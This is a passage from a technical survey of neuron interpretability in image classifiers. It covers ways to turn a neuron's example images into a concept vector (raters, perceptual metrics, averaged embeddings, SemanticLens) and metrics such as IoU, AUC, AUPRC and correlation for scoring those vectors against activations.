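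Researchers can also decide beforehand which neurons are worth splitting. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index for ranking neurons by how polysemantic they seem, so that researchers can use methods like PURE only on the most promising ones.

Even with a good algorithm, the right way to split the images can be unclear. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron whose top images show toy windmills and dogs. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, as most people probably would. The contributions from the lower layer don't separate them, and the neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both the windmills' sails and the dogs' ears. Splitting the images would make each group easier to recognize but would hide the one thing the neuron detects. Images that should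 be separated can also end up together. When many of a neuron's top images come from a single class, such as lacewings, their contributions are so similar that PURE puts them in one group and all the other images in the second, whatever those show.

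## Turning a set of images into a concept vector

Once a researcher has settled on an example set, divided into groups or not, a similarity rule has to give every image in the probing dataset a value. If $E_k = \{e_1, \dots, e_m\}$ is the example set of neuron $k$, the rule is a function $r$ that takes one new image and the whole set and returns one number:

$$c_i = r(x_i, E_k).$$

The numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$ make up the concept vector. Most rules compare the new image with each example and combine the $m$ comparisons into a single value. The comparison method determines which resemblances count, such as color, shape or subject. When the examples show several unrelated things, it matters most how the comparisons are combined.

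The new images should not include the examples, because under some rules an example compared with itself gets the highest possible value, even if the rule is poor. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation on data that wasn't used to produce it.

### Asking people

A researcher can show people the example set and a new image, and ask whether the image belongs with the others. As with the word "dog", the image's entry is the share of people who say yes. With $P$ people,

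$$c_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} y_{ip},$$

where $y_{ip}$ is 1 if person $p$ says yes to image $i$ and 0 otherwise.

This rule avoids the blind spots of an encoder, but the values are imprecise when there are few raters. If 70% of people would accept an image, the share among ten raters will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many raters. Adding raters doesn't help if everyone draws the same wrong conclusion from the examples. If a neuron responds to fur but all nine example photographs happen to show pets, most people may reject a photograph of a bear, however many are asked.

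Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked their participants which of two new images activates the neuron more, which is a different question. A statistical model can turn many such choices into one value per image. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives each image a score $s_i$ and assumes that people choose image $i$ over image $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a chance of about 73%. The researcher finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices and uses them as the concept vector. Every image has to appear in several pairs, so this method would need many more answers than the original experiments collected. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that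 those experiments already cost $12,000.

### Perceptual metrics

To avoid that expense, Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a perceptual metric, a formula that estimates how different two images look to a person. They relied mostly on LPIPS, which passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. At several layers $\ell$, it measures the distance $d_\ell$ between the activations that the two images produce. In simplified form, it then adds up these distances with learned weights $w_\ell$:

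$$d(x, y) = \sum_\ell w_\ell \, d_\ell(x, y).$$

The most obvious way to apply the metric to an example set is to average over the examples,

$$c_i = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(x_i, e_j),$$

where the minus sign gives closer images higher values. DreamSim, a newer metric whose developers trained it on people's judgments of which images look more alike, would fit into the same formula.

Klindt and colleagues used the closest example instead of the average. For each new image, their program computed

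$$\mathrm{sim}(x, E_k) = \max_{j = 1, \dots, 9} \mathrm{sim}(x, e_j)$$

over the neuron's nine most strongly activating images. Given two new images, it chose the one with the higher value. They compared its choices with those of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's participants for neurons in four layers of a ResNet-50. As a measure of agreement they used the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. It reached 0.71 at best in the two earlier layers, and the agreement was weaker in the later ones. They call the metric a good first proxy for human judgment, but even 0.71 leaves many disagreements.

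The weaker results in later layers are consistent with how LPIPS works. It compares activations position by position, so a dog on the left of one photograph and a dog on the right of another count as different, while two photographs with the same layout and texture count as similar. Neurons in later layers, however, more often respond to an object wherever it appears.

Klindt and colleagues also tried two simpler comparisons, one using the images' average color and one using whether they share a class label. With all three comparisons, the program got worse at picking the more strongly activating image when both images came from less extreme parts of the neuron's range. A concept vector also needs values for images in the middle of the range, so a rule's success at telling extremes apart may overstate how good it is.

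### Averaging the embeddings

Instead of a metric for pairs of images, a researcher can use an encoder $F$ and summarize the whole example set as one point:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F(e_j), \qquad c_i = \cos\big(F(x_i), \vartheta_k\big).$$

This is closely related to averaging over pairs. If every embedding has length 1, then

$$\cos\big(F(x_i), \vartheta_k\big) = \frac{1}{\|\vartheta_k\|} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(F(x_i), F(e_j)\big).$$

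For a given neuron, the factor $1/\|\vartheta_k\|$ is the same for every new image. Comparing images with the average embedding therefore ranks them in the same order as averaging the $m$ separate cosine similarities, but takes one comparison per image instead of $m$.

The factor does matter for comparing values between neurons. If the examples are nearly identical, $\|\vartheta_k\|$ is close to 1. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel out and $\|\vartheta_k\|$ is small. Dividing by it then raises all the values, so a new image can score close to 1 without closely resembling any of the examples.

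If the examples are crops, a researcher can also crop the new photographs without using the neuron's activations. The researcher cuts each photograph into overlapping patches, embeds every patch, and keeps the highest similarity to the concept vector. With 20 patches per photograph, this takes 20 times as many embeddings as using whole photographs.

### SemanticLens

Dreyer and colleagues built SemanticLens, the most complete system based on averaged embeddings. It searches, labels and compares the neurons of whole networks. According to Fraunhofer HHI, where they developed it, their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

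The system first retrieves the images that activate each neuron most strongly, usually 30 of them. In vision transformers, last-layer activations can be negative, so Dreyer and colleagues also collect the images with the lowest activations and treat them as examples for an additional neuron. This gives concepts that suppress a neuron their own examples and average.

Next, the system traces the activation back to the pixels and crops each image, much as *PURE* does. This tracing method was not available for transformers, so for those models Dreyer and colleagues approximate it by enlarging the activation grid to the size of the image.

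An encoder then embeds the crops, and the system averages each neuron's embeddings into one vector $\vartheta_k$. The standard encoder is Mobile-CLIP, a small version of CLIP. The vectors form a searchable database that links each neuron to the images used to compute its vector.

Dreyer and colleagues justify the crops with the example of a nose neuron and an eye neuron. Both are active on almost every photograph of a face, so their activation vectors are nearly the same, but their crops show different things. This helps to tell the neurons apart but can make it harder to predict their activations. For prediction, neurons with nearly identical activation vectors should have nearly identical concept vectors, and the averaged embeddings of these crops may lie far apart.

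To search the database, a user enters a phrase or an image, whose embedding $q$ the system compares with every neuron:

$$a_k = \cos(\vartheta_k, q) - \cos(\vartheta_k, q_0).$$

Here $a_k$ is a single alignment score, not the activation vector. The "null" embedding $q_0$ comes from the same phrase without its content, for example "an image of a close up of". Subtracting the neuron's similarity to $q_0$ removes whatever the neuron has in common with any phrase of that form. In a well-trained ResNet-50, the query "person" led to one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. Other queries found neurons for watermarks, bioluminescence, and Hamburg, with its harbor scenes.

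A search uses cosine similarity to rank neurons for one query. Computing the same similarity between one neuron and many images produces a concept vector, which ranks the images for that neuron. Dreyer and colleagues mostly demonstrate searching and labelling, so their results are indirect evidence about how well an averaged embedding predicts activations.

### How well the averages capture neurons

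To label the neurons, the system compares each average with a list of phrases and assigns the closest phrase, or none if the match is too weak. In the last layer of the ResNet-50, it assigned "dog" to 146 of the 2,048 neurons, "insect" to 34, "food" to 32 and "bird" to 31.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels with synthetic images. They generated 40 images for every candidate label $t$ and recorded the neuron's average activation $\bar f_k(t)$ on them. The score of a label is

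$$\phi_k(t) = \frac{\bar f_k(t) - \min_{t'} \bar f_k(t')}{\max_{t'} \bar f_k(t') - \min_{t'} \bar f_k(t')},$$

which is 1 if no other label's images activate the neuron more strongly. They compared SemanticLens with INVERT, which matches activations with human annotations, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches them with labels guessed by CLIP. The table shows mean scores over 200 neurons for two of the five networks and three lists of labels: ImageNet's class names, Broden's mixture of objects, parts, colors and textures, and PACO's objects and object parts.

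| Network and labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| ResNet-50, Broden | 0.086 | 0.343 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| ResNet-50, PACO | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| VGG-13, ImageNet | 0.200 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.583 |
| VGG-13, Broden | 0.209 | 0.474 | 0.541 | 0.393 |
| VGG-13, PACO | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.487 | 0.534 |

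No method is best in every case. SemanticLens does best with PACO's labels in both networks. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, since object parts fill only a small area of a photograph. SemanticLens does worst on VGG-13 with the other two label lists.

The number of examples also had different effects in the two kinds of network. In the ResNets, the labels improved up to about 20 examples and then leveled off. In the VGG networks, when Dreyer and colleagues ranked images by maximum activation, the labels were best with five examples and got worse with each addition. When they ranked by average activation, the scores stayed fairly stable. They hypothesize that VGG neurons are harder to interpret and have less consistent example sets, and that adding examples therefore makes the average more diffuse.

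They suggest a weighted average as a possible improvement. A simple version would weight each example by its activation:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{\sum_j f_k(e_j)\, F(e_j)}{\sum_j f_k(e_j)}.$$

When Schmalwasser and colleagues choose a text description for a set of 100 images, they give more weight to the images that best match the concept direction. This reduces the influence of weak matches, but it can't help if a neuron responds strongly to two unrelated concepts.

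### Comparing networks and finding faults

Averaged embeddings make it possible to compare neurons from different networks, provided the same encoder produced them. For two networks $M$ and $N$, Dreyer and colleagues find the closest counterpart in $N$ for each neuron in $M$ and average the similarities:

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} \max_{j \in N} \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j).$$

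The order of the networks matters. If $M$ has neurons for dogs and birds and $N$ has only the same dog neuron, $S_{N \to M}$ is 1 but $S_{M \to N}$ is lower, because $M$'s bird neuron has no good counterpart in $N$.

Dreyer and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes through the data with one trained for 600. Both had neurons for birds. But the network trained for 90 passes had a neuron for a mop-like texture, which it used to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The network trained for 600 had a separate neuron for the dog.

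SemanticLens also finds which neurons matter for a decision by tracing each output back to the neurons that contributed to it. Dreyer and colleagues used this to check how the longer-trained ResNet-50 recognizes an ox. They listed features that should matter, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and features that shouldn't, such as palm trees and carts. Several important neurons matched the second list, including neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training photos.

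They then generated images that contained these features but no ox. Here the AUC is the probability that a random ox photograph gets a higher "ox" output than a random generated image. It was above 0.98 when the images contained one of the three features and 0.91 when they contained all three. "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the latter. The search had therefore found features that influence the output, although the network still distinguished most of these images from real oxen.

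In a second audit, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on medical images to examine a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions as melanoma or not. Using the embeddings, they found neurons for rulers, band-aids and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the classifier. Separately, they retrained the network on images with artificially added artifacts. Both measures improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

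But the network without the 40 neurons remained sensitive to the artifacts. Giving the images a reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining made it much more robust. Other neurons probably carried the same information but didn't match any of the search phrases closely enough to be found.

### Two meanings and one average

Averaging a neuron's example images can go wrong when the neuron has two meanings. Suppose each embedding is a direction in a plane, described by an angle, and a neuron responds to both apples and sports. Its examples are two photographs of apples, at 0 and 10 degrees, and two of sports, at 80 and 90 degrees. The average of all four points to 45 degrees, which is not close to any of them. Averaging each group separately gives 5 degrees for apples and 85 degrees for sports, both close to the photographs in their group.

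The table shows a test of the explanation on six new photographs. It gives each photograph's cosine similarity to the single average and to the nearer group average, with negative values replaced by 0.

| New photograph | Angle | Activation | Single average | Nearer group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl of apples | 5° | 9 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Football match | 85° | 8 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Picnic on a lawn | 45° | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
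| Fruit stall in a park | 40° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Stadium parking lot | 135° | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Circuit board | 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single average ranks the picnic and the fruit stall first because they partly resemble both groups, though the neuron barely responds to them. The apples and the football match each closely resemble only one group. Scoring each photograph against the nearer group average correctly ranks these two first.

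The concept vector's values are still poor predictions of the activations. The picnic still gets 0.77 and the parking lot rises from 0 to 0.64, although the neuron doesn't activate on either. How much this matters depends on the formula that compares the concept vector with the activations, since some formulas use only the order of the images.

The problem persists in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, even though few photographs will lie exactly halfway between two unrelated groups. If a set consists of $g$ equally large groups at right angles to one another, a photograph at the center of any group has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{g}$ to the average, which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.5 for four. The problem is worse when the groups are unequal. If 27 of 30 examples show apples and 3 show sports, typical apples score 0.99 and typical sports scenes only 0.11. The average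 then describes an apple detector and leaves the activations on sports scenes unexplained.

### The nearest example or group

The remedy in the table is to embed and average each group separately and let the closest one decide. If $\vartheta_{k,1}, \dots, \vartheta_{k,g}$ are the group averages,

$$c_i = \max_{h = 1, \dots, g} \cos\big(F(x_i), \vartheta_{k,h}\big).$$

Taking the maximum treats the meanings as alternatives, so a photograph fits if it resembles either the apples or the sports scenes. However, clustering may group the images wrongly. If it puts apples and sports scenes in the same group, that group's average again mixes the two meanings.

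Scoring each image by its similarity to the nearest example, as Klindt and colleagues did, avoids grouping. The six photographs then score 1.00, 1.00, 0.82, 0.87, 0.71 and 0, the same order as with the group averages. However, a single odd example can distort the scores. If a photograph of a bridge has slipped in among 30 examples, every new photograph of a bridge will score highly, whereas an average over all 30 would hardly change. Adding examples can also only raise scores, so more images look like a match as the set grows. Averaging the similarities to the three or four closest examples would be a compromise, though it would lower the scores of images with a rare meaning that only one or two examples share.

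### Training a classifier

None of the rules so far uses images that fail to activate the neuron, but a linear classifier does. The researcher embeds the examples along with a set of other images and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$c_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot F(x_i) + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the examples and close to 0 for the others. Kim and colleagues built their concept directions in a similar way, but from collected images of a concept and the activations of the network under study. For explaining a neuron, its own top images would take the place of the collected ones, and an outside encoder would supply the embeddings.

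The concept vector depends on which other images the researcher chooses to contrast with the examples. Random photographs are easy to get, but some may activate the neuron almost as strongly as the examples, and the classifier would wrongly treat them as counterexamples. If the other images are all very different from the examples, a crude distinction such as animals against everything else may be enough to separate the two sets. FALCON, a labelling method that Dreyer and colleagues describe, uses images that look similar to the top images but activate the neuron only weakly. These images would force a classifier to rely on finer differences.

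They would also let it represent suppression. For the neuron that responds to Border Collies unless a Leonberger is present, photographs of both breeds together would be good counterexamples, and the classifier could assign a negative weight to features of the Leonberger. A simpler method with a similar effect is to average the most and the least activating images separately and subtract one similarity from the other:

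$$c_i = \cos(F(x_i), \vartheta_k^{+}) - \cos(F(x_i), \vartheta_k^{-}).$$

The main risk of using a classifier is overfitting. In a space with 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 30 examples from 30 other images almost regardless of what they show. A classifier can therefore separate the training images perfectly without capturing what the examples have in common, so only its performance on new images is a useful test.

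A single linear classifier can also fail when a neuron has several meanings. In the plane of the six photographs, a straight boundary cuts the circle of directions into two arcs. Any arc that contains both the apples and the football match also contains either the picnic and the fruit stall, which lie between them on one side, or the parking lot and the circuit board, which lie between them on the other. More dimensions leave more room for a suitable boundary, but it is safer to train one classifier per group and take the highest value.

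### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, could replace the human raters. The researcher would give it the example set and a new image, ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of how well the image fits the set, and divide the rating by 10 to get $c_i$. Unlike a fixed formula, the model could also take instructions, such as a note that the examples may show several unrelated things.

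Oikarinen and colleagues describe a close counterpart for text. Bills and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a written explanation of a neuron and had it predict the neuron's activations. The predictions, scaled to between 0 and 1, serve as the concept vector. MAIA, another system that Dreyer and colleagues discuss, already uses a vision-language model to collect and crop images that strongly activate a neuron and to run further tests, but its final output is a text description.

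A model that rates images may also rely on words, by first summarizing the examples as "dogs" and then checking whether the new image shows a dog. The concept vector then represents a text explanation and loses whatever the examples showed beyond the word. The loss would be greatest for patterns without a common name, like those that excite high-low frequency detectors. Repeating the test with the examples reordered or the question reworded would at least show how stable the ratings are.

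### What each rule costs

Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons with 30 examples each, and the probing dataset contains 50,000 new images. The table shows how much work it takes to compute a concept vector for every neuron, and where researchers have used the rule or a similar one.

| Rule | Work for the whole layer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people say yes or no | 1 billion judgments | Choices between two images (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
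| Perceptual metric, averaged | 3 billion comparisons of two images | LPIPS with the nearest example (Klindt and colleagues) |
| Average embedding | 111,440 embeddings, 102 million cosines | Searching and labelling neurons (Dreyer and colleagues) |
| Nearest example | 111,440 embeddings, 3 billion cosines | Imitating people's choices, with LPIPS (Klindt and colleagues) |
| Linear classifier | The same embeddings plus counterexamples, 2,048 classifiers | Concepts defined by collected images (Kim and colleagues) |
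| Vision-language model | 102 million queries with 31 images each | Predictions from text explanations (Bills and colleagues) |

Only the average embedding and the nearest example have been used for this task with neurons' own top images and an automatic comparison. The other rules adapt methods from related tasks. Cosines take so little compute that the embedding-based rules can cover every neuron and every image, while people and vision-language models can realistically rate only a sample. A researcher could have people rate a few hundred images for a few dozen neurons, use the ratings to choose an embedding-based rule, and compute the remaining values with that rule.

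## Scoring a concept vector against the neuron's activations

Once a similarity rule has produced a concept vector $c$, scoring the explanation means comparing $c$ with the neuron's activations $a_k$, a list of the same length. The formula is the same whether the entries of $c$ come from ten raters, a dataset's labels or the embeddings of 30 photographs. NeuronEval, the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, relies on this and breaks every evaluation into four choices: the source of the concept vector, the probing dataset, the granularity (one activation per image, per pixel or per word), and the metric that turns the two vectors into a score. Evaluations from 19 studies fit the scheme, although they look very different. The studies used many metrics, often without justification, so Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them.

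### The main metrics

Several metrics need yes-or-no vectors. For the neuron, the usual method is to enter 1 for the highest activations, say the top 5%, and 0 for the rest. For the concept, values of 0.5 or more become 1. Let $TP$ be the number of inputs that activate the neuron and that the concept marks, $FN$ the number that activate the neuron but that the concept leaves out, and $FP$ the number that the concept marks but that leave the neuron inactive. Then

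$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall is the share of active inputs that the concept marks, and precision is the share of marked inputs that are active. Intersection over union (IoU) penalizes both active inputs that the concept misses and marked inputs that are inactive. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Some papers treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, which swaps the names "recall" and "precision".

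AUC accepts graded concept values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher concept value than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. If $P$ is the set of active inputs and $N$ the set of inactive ones,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big).$$

A forced-choice test measures nearly the same thing, since each trial is a choice of which of two images activates the neuron more. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also uses only the order of the concept values. It is the average precision as the threshold for $c$ is lowered step by step, with each step weighted by its gain in recall.

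Pearson correlation uses the full values of both vectors:

$$\rho(a_k, c) = \frac{\sum_i (a_{k,i} - \bar a_k)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_{k,i} - \bar a_k)^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}},$$

where $\bar a_k$ and $\bar c$ are the averages. This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's average.

The earlier example with six animal pictures, in which the neuron responds only to the three pets, shows how the metrics differ.

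| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" gets perfect recall and "dog" gets perfect precision, so neither metric can single out "pet", but the other three can. (The correlation for "animal" is undefined because its concept vector is constant. 0 would be a sensible value, since a constant vector can't be used to tell which pictures activate the neuron.) AUC looks as good as IoU here only because half of the pictures activate the neuron.

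### Deleting and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors in this example into sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept vector for a neuron and replaces each entry with 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra labels test marks additional inputs at random until about twice as many are marked, which imitates an explanation that is too general. Both changes make a good explanation worse, so the score should fall.

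The checks covered eight settings with vision and language models, and simulated neurons whose activations match a concept exactly. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version. Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed. F1 and IoU give the same ranking, and correlation is cosine similarity after centering, so the five amount to roughly three distinct metrics.

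The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |

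Labeling more inputs with the concept never lowers recall, because recall is calculated only over the inputs that activate the neuron. Removing labels lowers precision for about half the neurons, as expected by chance, because a random half of the labeled inputs has, on average, the same share of activating inputs as the full set.

Errors in real explanations aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced ImageNet classes with their nearest broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Recall still never fell, and IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons. AUC fell for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% for random extra labels, but it still failed the test by a wide margin.

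Recall has remained popular because it needs human judgments only on the strongly activating images, while the other metrics need the whole concept vector. This reason does not apply to example sets with an embedding-based rule, since computing $c$ for every image takes almost no effort.

### Why rare neurons cause the failures

Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and an explanation marks those 10 and 10 others. Half of its predictions are wrong, so IoU is 0.5. For the AUC, each active image ties with the 10 wrongly marked images and beats the remaining 9,980 inactive ones:

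$$\text{AUC} = \frac{9{,}980 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10}{9{,}990} \approx 0.9995.$$

The explanation's accuracy, meaning the share of all images on which the concept and the neuron agree, is only 0.0005 lower than that of a perfect explanation. The next table shows the same calculation for neurons that are active more often, always with an explanation that marks twice as many images as it should.

| Active images | Marked images | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
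|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

AUC and accuracy divide the errors by the number of inactive images, which is very large for a neuron that rarely activates. IoU ignores images that are both inactive and unmarked, so their number doesn't affect it. Correlation rises a little as the neuron activates less often but levels off near 0.71.

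The results on real networks fit this explanation. AUC passed both checks for every neuron in a setting with bird photographs, where the neurons were trained to detect features such as wing color and each feature appeared in at least 5% of the images. It did not do so on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images. Sparse autoencoder features are rare by design, so the choice of metric matters even more for them.

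Correlation also fails with top-and-random sampling, for a related reason. Bills and colleagues used this sampling for language models, taking half of the evaluated inputs from the neuron's strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs in each half. If an explanation wrongly marks 10 of 10,000 images, 25 random images have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of those 10. The evidence then comes almost entirely from the neuron's strongest activations, as with recall. Weighting the sampled inputs to undo the oversampling would solve the problem.

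### Neurons whose concept is known

Passing the sanity checks is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with a known meaning, mainly those in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They scored every neuron against every candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They again used AUPRC for this, this time over pairs, where perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives almost 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, IoU 0.814, AUC 0.765, recall 0.672, and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.661.

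This test separates the metrics less sharply, since precision scored 0.804, just behind IoU, despite failing a sanity check. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that neurons in the last layer may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that people want to explain.

They also advise against cosine similarity despite its good results. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-feature neurons, cosine similarity's score on this test dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics didn't change. A constant shift in a hidden neuron's activations doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it out. With example sets, the same problem can arise from a shift in the concept vector. If even unrelated photographs have embeddings with a clearly positive similarity, the whole concept vector contains a constant shift. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each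 vector's average.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the same 1,400 neurons using both ImageNet's labels and values estimated by SigLIP, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. Correlation scored 0.94 with the labels but only 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates, for which AUPRC scored highest at 0.75. This is especially relevant to image-based concept vectors because it suggests that, although the same formulas can be applied to a concept vector from any source, the best one may depend on the source.

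### Scoring the six photographs

We can use the same metrics to score the two candidate concept vectors for the neuron that responds to apples and sports. The neuron's activations on the six new photographs were $(9, 8, 0, 1, 0, 0)$.

| Metric | Single average | Nearer group average |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AUC, apples and football count as active | 0.5 | 1 |
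| IoU of the two highest values in each vector | 0 | 1 |
| IoU, values of 0.5 or more count as marked | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All the metrics prefer the group averages except the last, which reverses the order. At a threshold of 0.5, the single average marks the apples, the football match, the picnic and the fruit stall, and the group averages mark the parking lot as well. IoU is a sound metric, but the standard rounding rule makes it favor the worse explanation. (Six photographs are of course too few for a real evaluation. With so few, even the correlation of 0.64 could easily arise by chance.)

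### Graded similarity values

The threshold of 0.5 makes sense when $c_i$ is the share of people who see a dog in the picture, because it then means a majority. A cosine similarity of 0.5 has no such meaning, and typical values depend on the encoder and on how varied the examples are. Marking the same number of images as the neuron activates on, as in the row for the two highest values, avoids choosing a threshold. But this requires the neuron's activation frequency, which can't be determined from an example set.

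Correlation needs no threshold, but it can understate how well a rule works for a neuron that rarely activates. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images activate a neuron, all equally strongly. Their similarity values lie around 0.8, and those of the other 9,990 images around 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The rule separates the groups well, but the correlation is only about 0.16 because nearly all the variation in $c$ is among the inactive images, where the neuron's activation doesn't vary.

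A threshold of 0.7 would mark about eight of the ten active images and almost none of the others, giving an IoU of about 0.8 and a correlation of about 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would also mark some 230 inactive images, and IoU would be 0.04. AUPRC depends only on the order of the values and would usually exceed 0.9 without any adjustment. This may partly explain why AUPRC did best with SigLIP's estimates.

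It therefore seems wise to report AUPRC alongside correlation for image-based vectors, or to convert the similarities to a better scale before computing the correlation. A researcher could choose the threshold or the conversion on a separate group of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the metrics' settings this way, using 5% of the neurons. However, one threshold may not suit every neuron.

### Images outside the set, and generated images

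An example set shows some of the images that fit the explanation, but images outside the set may also fit. If a collection has 50 flamingos and the example set shows nine, entering 1 for those nine and 0 for everything else would mislabel the other 41. A similarity rule is meant to fill in the entries for images outside the set.

Tests with generated images have the same gap. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, evaluate a text explanation by turning it into pictures with a text-to-image model and recording the neuron's activations on them. They compare these with the activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their scores is an AUC, the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The other is the mean activation difference,

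$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. To check the method, they took output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names between 0.44 and 0.49. For hidden neurons of a ResNet-50, labels from INVERT scored 0.96 and those from CLIP-Dissect 0.95, while MILAN's scored 0.44, no better than guessing. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to depict, so its low score partly reflects the test.

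The control set usually contains the concept too. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of every class, so a test of "flamingo" that uses 50 generated flamingos as positives counts 50 real ones as negatives. If the neuron responds to all 100 equally, IoU is 0.5 even though the explanation is right. *CoSy*'s AUC is still 0.9995, because the mislabelled photographs are only 0.1% of the 50,000 in the control set.

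A score that barely changes when half the labels are missing can't show that an explanation covers only half of what the neuron responds to. *CoSy*'s AUC treats the concept as the truth and ranks images by activation, the reverse of the AUC defined above. This version fails the missing labels test, as does MAD. For the neuron that responds to apples and sports, "apples" alone could get a nearly perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model label all the images, including the control set, or combining precision on generated images with recall on real ones.

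When the explanation already consists of images, comparing the neuron's activations on them with those on a control set requires no image generator. The result is meaningless for the neuron's own top images, because they were chosen for activating the neuron most and the AUC is therefore 1 by construction.

Feature visualizations make the comparison more informative. *VITAL* (2025), a paper on generating them, reports AUC and MAD for 90 neurons, using the 50 real images that most activate each neuron as the control set. The scores measure whether the synthetic image activates the neuron more than those real images do, but not whether someone who sees it could predict the neuron's response to a new photograph.

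### Which images to score, and how many

The scored images must exclude the examples. It is better to divide the probing dataset at random beforehand, take the examples from one part and compute the score on the other, than to remove the examples afterwards. If a neuron is active on 10 images and 9 of them become examples, removing those 9 leaves only one active image for the evaluation.

Even then, a rare neuron leaves little to score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score on a random sample can lie from the score on the whole population of images. For several metrics, the error is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no larger than

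$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

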